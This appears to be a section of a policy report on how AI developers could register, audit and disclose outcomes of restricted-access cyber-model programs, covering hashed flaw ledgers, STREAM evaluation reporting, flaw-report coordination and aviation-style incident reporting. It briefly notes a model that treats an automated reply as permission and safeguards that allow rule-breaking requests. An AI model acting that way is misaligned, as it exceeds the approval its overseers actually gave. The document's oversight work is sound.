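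### What Anthropic's hashes prove

Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, described earlier, uses cryptography to fix the content of a report while keeping it secret. Its Anthropic (2026) information page explains the method:

1. Anthropic writes up a flaw in a fixed format. The report includes the project, the location of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The format even specifies spacing, because one extra space would change the result.
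2. A public formula called SHA-3-512 turns the report into a short fingerprint, or hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that matches it.
3. Anthropic publishes the hash and its date, but not the report.
4. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic normally publishes the report.
5. Anyone can run the formula on that report and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

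If the text's hash matches the published one, the text existed when Anthropic published the hash, and nobody has changed it since. Anthropic can't, for example, quietly raise a flaw's original severity rating after an attack makes the news. If the outside review firm revises its rating, the ledger shows both ratings. Because the ledger is on Anthropic's website, a reader who wants independent proof of the date needs a copy that someone else saved at the time.

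A matching hash doesn't prove that the finding is true or that the list is complete. A false report can be hashed too. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, so readers can count the entries that are still sealed, but not the findings that Anthropic never entered.

Anthropic creates each hash in the ledger after finding the flaw, so the ledger doesn't register work in advance as a medical trial registry does. To register its scans, Anthropic could publish a hash of the list of projects it planned to examine, then reveal the list later. Readers would then learn in how many projects it found no flaws.

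Developers could seal other parts of a registry entry this way, but short facts need extra protection. If OpenAI published a hash of the sentence "We will admit 50 partners", a rival could hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 1,000 and look for the match. OpenAI could prevent this by adding a long random code to the text before hashing it, and would later reveal both the text and the code.

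### A sample registry entry

The entry below is for an invented program in which 50 partners use a restricted model for 90 days to find flaws in their own software. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* explains that US rules require trial sponsors to name their main and secondary measures and state when they will take them, and the entry follows this requirement.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
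| **Date registered** | February 15, 2027 |
| **Period of access** | March 1 to May 29, 2027 |
| **Purpose** | To measure how many serious flaws partners find and repair, and how often the safeguards fail |
| **Model version** | Example-Cyber 2.0 (exact version code), with cyber filters relaxed for approved accounts |
| **Admission criteria** | 50 organizations that maintain software for essential services, pass an identity check and meet published security requirements |
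| **Main measure** | Share of confirmed serious flaws that partners repair within 90 days of confirming them |
| **Other measures** | Applications and rejections; share of suspected flaws that prove real; share of legitimate requests blocked, from a random sample; accounts investigated and misuse confirmed |
| **Missing data** | The report will state how many partners gave no repair figures and leave their flaws out of the repair rate |
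| **Incident definition** | Any event in which the model, a user or a security failure causes harm or unauthorized action, or nearly does. Events from the same task or stolen login count as one incident |
| **Sealed information** | Hash of the partner list and the detailed test methods |
| **Changes** | Each change gets a date, a reason and a note on whether the developer had seen any results. Earlier text stays visible |
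| **Report dates** | June 28, 2027, for admissions, misuse and incidents; September 26, 2027, for everything else |

The entry has two report dates because, under the 90-day limit, a partner that confirms a flaw on the last day has until August 27 to repair it. Partners must therefore agree to keep reporting after their access ends. The rule on missing data would have made Anthropic's partner survey easier to interpret.

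A partner could improve its repair rate, the main measure, by confirming only the flaws that are easy to fix, so the report should also give the number of confirmed flaws. The incident count will also depend on partners' willingness to report incidents.

#### If the model changes midway

OpenAI replaces its cyber models so quickly that a 90-day program could easily outlast its model. Researchers who test AI models have the same problem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a strict solution, a test that locks its pass and fail criteria in advance, checks the model's version after every request, and stops if the version is wrong.

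A company repairing its software can't stop whenever the developer updates the model. But the developer can log which version handled each request and report results for each version separately.

An access program can also register a rule for future models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment registered this way on March 25, 2026. After testing 14 models, the researchers committed to using the same procedure on models that four developers had yet to release, and specified which models would count. A program could similarly state that the next cyber model in the same product line will replace the current one.

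The entry needs a log for changes that no rule anticipates. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of AI evaluations, logged 147 amendments and kept every negative result. But few readers will check 147 amendments, and a developer could hide an important change among trivial ones. The registry should therefore flag any change to the main measure, the incident definition or the report dates.

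#### If the goals are exploratory

Developers often start a program because they don't know what customers will do with a model. Choosing a main measure too early could make a useful program look like a failure. If partners repaired few flaws but used the model to stop several attacks in progress, the sample entry's main measure wouldn't count that benefit.

The developer can still report a surprise like this if it labels the result exploratory, meaning that it chose the measure after seeing the data. In the experiment registered in March 2026, the researchers used the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, for their confirmatory test and labeled their tests of five later models exploratory. A developer could register a surprising benefit as the main measure of the next program.

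A developer with no firm goals can still register plans to report figures it will have anyway, such as the numbers of rejected applications, suspended accounts and known incidents. Even if it calls every other result exploratory, the public will know that the program exists and when to expect a report.

#### If the entry reveals plans

Rivals could learn from a registry entry that a new model exists, when customers will get it and what the developer hopes to sell. This does little harm if the developer plans to announce the program anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their main cyber programs. It does more harm if the model is unannounced, but the developer could then seal the model's name and version until launch and publish only the dates, the number of partners and the measures.

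Attackers would be more interested in the partner list, since it would show who has access worth stealing. The sample entry therefore gives the number of partners and the kind of organization, but keeps their names and the detailed test methods sealed.

Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of registration, as medicine again shows. According to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't disclose which trials the reporting law covers, so outsiders have to infer it from other data. Sponsors of some trials can also get permission to delay results for up to two years, but the registry doesn't specify which kind of delay it has granted. The institute has to assume the full two years, so it may be late to list some trials as overdue. An AI registry should keep report dates and any extensions public, even if the developer seals nearly everything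 else.

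## How could outcomes be reported without exposing secrets or dangerous details?

A developer can publish totals, test methods and general lessons, and give the dangerous details to an independent party to confirm. Sixteen companies accepted a version of this idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). Under the commitments, companies should still share what they can't publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

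That promise lets each company decide what is disproportionate, and the public cannot tell if a company shares nothing. The table compares more specific designs using four tests.

| Design | Who receives the information | What it withholds | Who verifies it | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format for test results | The public | Dangerous test details | An independent party, for the withheld details | Readers can see the gap, but there is no penalty |
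| Shared flaw reports | Developers and agencies the finder chooses | Usually the details, until a fix exists | Each recipient | Nobody knows |
| Confidential incident reports, as in aviation | An independent body; the public gets the lessons | Identities | The body's analysts, in part | The person involved loses protection from penalties |
| Sharing among companies | Other members | Nearly everything, from the public | Other members, if anyone | Outsiders don't know |
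| Delayed, audited totals | The public | Names and exact small counts | An auditor | The auditor announces the missed date |

### A checklist for dangerous tests

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

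- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test concerns, and what score would rule it in or out
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** which model version the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance
- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or another comparison
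- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and who disagreed

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. One criterion asks for a sample question, which could be dangerous to publish from a weapons test. McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact one, using an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but leave the structure of the task, the approximate length of the removed passages and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. A reader can see that the model had to produce a long, specialized protocol, but doesn't get the details needed to carry it out.

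If a developer has to leave out more, it can show the material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. It then loses no points for the omission. The check is stronger if the third party also publishes separately, because the statement then appears somewhere the developer doesn't control. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has released its own reports on some pre-release assessments, including one of GPT-5.5.

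#### What three reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then the group settled disagreements. They sent the scores to the companies for comment.

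Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19.

Many of the gaps had little to do with secrecy. The o3 report gave a score of 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in a format where the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used the test's harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added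 scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Readers need the human scores to judge the risk, and publishing them would give an attacker almost no help.

The three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores can't show whether developers have adopted it. Reed and his coauthors also helped write the standard, and they concede that others could score some items differently. A larger limitation is that STREAM grades only the description of a test, so a poor test with a thorough description can get full marks.

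STREAM's approach to omissions would also work well for outcome data, which it doesn't cover. A restricted-access program could list every figure it was supposed to report, mark the ones it left out, and name the party that saw the omitted figures.

### Questions that leave a visible blank

A benchmark checklist misses risks that no benchmark measures. In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which describes areas where companies should be more open and lists specific technical questions that a developer could answer. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a new risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy.

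Fixed questions let readers see which ones a company skipped. In a free-form report, a company can leave out a subject without anyone noticing.

This advantage disappears if a company can also skip the exercise unnoticed. In its 2026 pilot, METR gave companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without public notice. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. METR may have needed these concessions to get several competitors to join a voluntary pilot. In future, it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

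Anthropic's risk reports follow a more regular pattern, in which Anthropic writes the report and METR publishes reviews of particular sections. The reviews of the August 2026 report came out on October 20 and November 5. A delay of two or three months is tolerable for a general account of risk, but a cyber model may already have a successor by then.

### Getting a flaw report to everyone it affects

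A trick that gets one model to ignore its limits may also work on a competitor's model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, calls for standardized flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a center to coordinate disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how a center could distribute reports by tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to all those tagged as cybersecurity problems.

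Standardized reports are the most developed option. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. It found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' systems too.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs people reporting abuse material to the proper authorities, since even sending evidence can be illegal. Everyone else sees only the questions relevant to their case, six of which are required. The person reporting the flaw can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies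 and databases at once.

FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally, so attackers can't steal a large collection of unfixed flaws from it. But this also means nobody can use it to find out how many flaws people reported or how quickly developers fixed them. A coordinating center would have to produce those figures.

The center is only partly in place. Longpre and colleagues write that several organizations have committed to connect to FLARE-AI, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* says the university's CERT Coordination Center is ready to take part in the reporting process. But the demonstration version sends reports to only "a few organizations", according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

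The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, rather than flaws in AI models. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it validates reports, removes duplicates and coordinates repairs, and participation is voluntary. If Anthropic and OpenAI sent their findings through Gold Eagle, it could publish how many were real, repeated or fixed, and serve as a neutral judge in the dispute over duplicates in Anthropic's ledger.

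#### Legal protection without access

The reward-program company HackerOne introduced a standard promise for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorized, agrees not to take legal action and waives some terms of service, according to HackerOne (2026). It also supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorized work. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* adds that companies can't withdraw the protection retroactively. However, companies must opt in to the AI version, while the version for ordinary software is on by default in new programs.

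The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Government protection is less consistent. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law four years ago. But none of ten state bills on advanced AI protects researchers who use AI in security work, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026).

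Legal protection also doesn't give a researcher access to a restricted model. Under HackerOne's promise, each company still defines which systems are open to testing, and the promise would hardly excuse someone who borrowed an approved user's login. Approved customers are therefore the outsiders most likely to find flaws in a model like GPT-6 Cyber. Their contracts should let them report those flaws to a coordinating center as well as to the developer.

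Developers reward people who report flaws to them directly. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its highest payout for a flaw in its own software to $172,000, including bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). A competitor with the same flaw benefits only if someone passes the report on.

How long a finder should wait before publishing depends on the flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that are reproducible, could soon cause harm and have a feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. This makes sense because waiting protects users only if a fix is coming. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra tends to treat an automated reply as permission. That problem may have no quick fix, and customers can start working around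 it as soon as they know.

### What AI could borrow from aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, has received the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly like this:

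1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes a problem to NASA.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which then serves as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details.
4. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and publishes lessons in a monthly bulletin.

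The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within 10 days and had no violations in the previous five years.

Crashes must be reported through a separate system, so confidential reporting adds near misses to a record that already includes the disasters. AI has less mandatory reporting. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reported in September 2026 that no US system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behavior when they discover it, and that state laws mostly require disclosure only after serious harm.

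#### Which features carry over

Sending reports to an independent organization would work for AI too. The organization should have no power to punish and nothing to gain from looking good, so a university center like CERT is a better candidate than the US government's AI center, whose public reports stopped in 2026.

Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but AI has so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one a report describes, as with the states' anonymized summaries. Preventing this would mean also removing the details of what happened, which would leave little to learn from.

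The system could protect the identities of people who report, even if it can't hide which developer is involved. In a large program, a report from "a security team at a partner" could come from many organizations. For incidents inside a developer, the bulletin could publish only the general lesson, such as "don't let a model treat an automated reply as approval". Readers wouldn't see the evidence behind the advice, so the independent body should keep the full report and release it after a fixed period.

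Developers could copy the protection from penalties without waiting for a law, by promising that a partner that promptly reports an unintended incident won't lose access because of the incident. That would remove one reason for partners to keep quiet. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate misuse or a partner that ignores repeated warnings.

Protecting the developers themselves is riskier, because the rule that shields one pilot who reports could also let a large company avoid paying for harm it caused. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, the new presidential task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. It would be better to have official confirmation before relying on this. Any such policy should reduce only regulators' penalties, and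 victims should keep their right to prompt notice and compensation.

Like the incidents that developers choose to disclose, voluntary reports can't show how often something happens.

### Do companies actually share what they learn?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents in early 2025. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the OECD's collects the most kinds of information. It has 29 fields, seven of them required. A shared format would let researchers combine reports from different countries without guessing whether "harm" has the same meaning in each database.

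There is little evidence that the framework has been adopted. Longpre and colleagues still found incompatible categories across reporting systems, and they based FLARE-AI's list of harms on a different organization's. The OECD contributed to their consultation, so its work may have influenced FLARE-AI's design in other ways. Because the framework doesn't require anyone to report, it can only standardize the reports that people choose to make.

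The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a scheme for deciding who sees the details of biological safety tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) puts research questions, main findings and study limitations in a public tier. In-depth methods and fully specified threat models go to trusted networks, and specific model vulnerabilities stay private.

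The tiers are a reasonable guide to what is dangerous, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the tier for some items, including the main findings, can change with the result of the evaluation. An alarming finding may well need more secrecy. But if developers publish reassuring results and move alarming ones to a private tier, the public record will be biased even if every decision was responsible. A simple fix would be to say publicly when a result has moved to a more restricted tier.

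The Forum's members also agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other, but outsiders can't easily tell how often they do. If any private warning went out before OpenAI's public statement on Hugging Face, it didn't prompt Anthropic to review its own evaluations.

A company can join a reporting scheme without sharing information through it. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook with checklists for reporting AI security threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025), but their contributions don't show that they have used the checklists.

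The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July 2026, plans to analyze incidents, notify affected parties and identify safety failures that recur across members. It had more than 120 members by August 4, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Those three run the largest restricted-access programs, so without them the alliance would miss many of the incidents it most needs to study.

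### Publishing later, and in ranges

Delayed publication works best when the release date is set in advance. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Officials can speak fairly freely, and the public knows when it will see the rest. A developer could likewise publish quarterly totals after three months and an account of each serious incident after a year, unless an independent reviewer agreed to an extension. Anyone harmed by an incident would still need private notice immediately.

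Reporting a range instead of an exact count can conceal small numbers. American technology companies already report secret national security demands for customer data this way. Some of their ranges start at zero, though, so readers can't tell whether a company received any demands. An AI program should report zero separately.

#### An invented program with 200 partners

Suppose a developer gives 200 organizations a cyber model with relaxed safeguards. Each quarter the developer publishes counts as ranges (0, 1–4, 5–9, 10–24, 25–49 and 50–99), while an auditor sees the exact figures.

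| Figure for the quarter | Auditor sees | Public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with access | 200 | 200 |
| Applications approved | 62 | 50–99 |
| Applications refused | 28 | 25–49 |
| Partners with confirmed misuse | 3 | 1–4 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, from a random sample of 2,000 | 58 (2.9%) | 2–4% |
| Requests the safeguards allowed | 2 million | About 2 million |
| Allowed requests that broke the rules, from a random sample of 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 0.01–0.1% |

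Readers can calculate that the developer refused between 20% and 49% of applicants:

- Lowest: 25 ÷ (25 + 99) ≈ 20%
- Highest: 49 ÷ (49 + 50) ≈ 49%

The true rate is 31%. The range is wide, but it rules out a program that rejects or admits nearly everyone. If the developer also published the exact total of 90 decisions, at most 40 could be refusals, because at least 50 were approvals, and the range would narrow to between 28% and 44%. Since refusals reveal little that is sensitive, the developer could publish the exact number of refusals.

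Readers lose almost no information when the error rates are given as ranges. If 58 of 2,000 sampled requests were wrongly blocked, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.2% to 3.7%, so an exact figure would look more precise than it is.

The most useful result comes from combining two rows. One shows confirmed misuse by between 0.5% and 2% of partners, and the other shows that 0.01–0.1% of the 2 million allowed requests, or between 200 and 2,000, broke the rules. One careless partner could account for most of those requests, or many partners could have broken the rules without the developer noticing. Either way, readers would know that the misuse count alone isn't enough to judge the program.

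#### What small counts could still reveal

Reporting the number of partners with misuse as 1–4 stops those partners from working out how many others there were. An exact count of two would tell each of them that there was one other. But readers can sometimes work out exact counts by combining ranges. Suppose the developer reports 1–4 partners with misuse in each of four quarters, and also 1–4 for the whole year. If no partner was counted in more than one quarter, there must have been exactly one in each.

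Breaking the figures down by industry is riskier. If only three partners run water systems and the report shows misuse in that group, customers will suspect all three. A partner that disappears from the public membership list in the same quarter will attract suspicion too, perhaps wrongly. The developer could combine small industries and report misuse for the past 12 months instead of each quarter. The auditor should compare each new report with earlier ones before publication, to check that the ranges don't reveal any partner's identity.

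#### What the auditor would have to do

Besides checking the developer's addition, the auditor should match the admission figures to the log of decisions and choose the random samples itself, so that the developer can't pick easy cases. It should also reread some investigations that the developer closed without finding misuse. Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails that record which files an evaluator opened. These would help the developer trust the auditor with partners' names.

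Some partners may not let the developer keep their requests. If 30 of the 200 refuse, the report should state that the samples cover only the other 170. Those 30 could behave differently, especially if they refused because their work is sensitive.

Many developers don't promise internal audits in their published safety policies, so an outside auditor would add a check that those policies lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies of 12 companies, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company may do more than it promises, but outsiders can't rely on checks it hasn't committed to.

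The contract should also let the auditor publish a short statement on a fixed date without the developer's approval. If the figures are ready, the auditor confirms them in the statement or explains what it couldn't check. If the developer has supplied nothing, the auditor can say that the report is missing without naming any partners.
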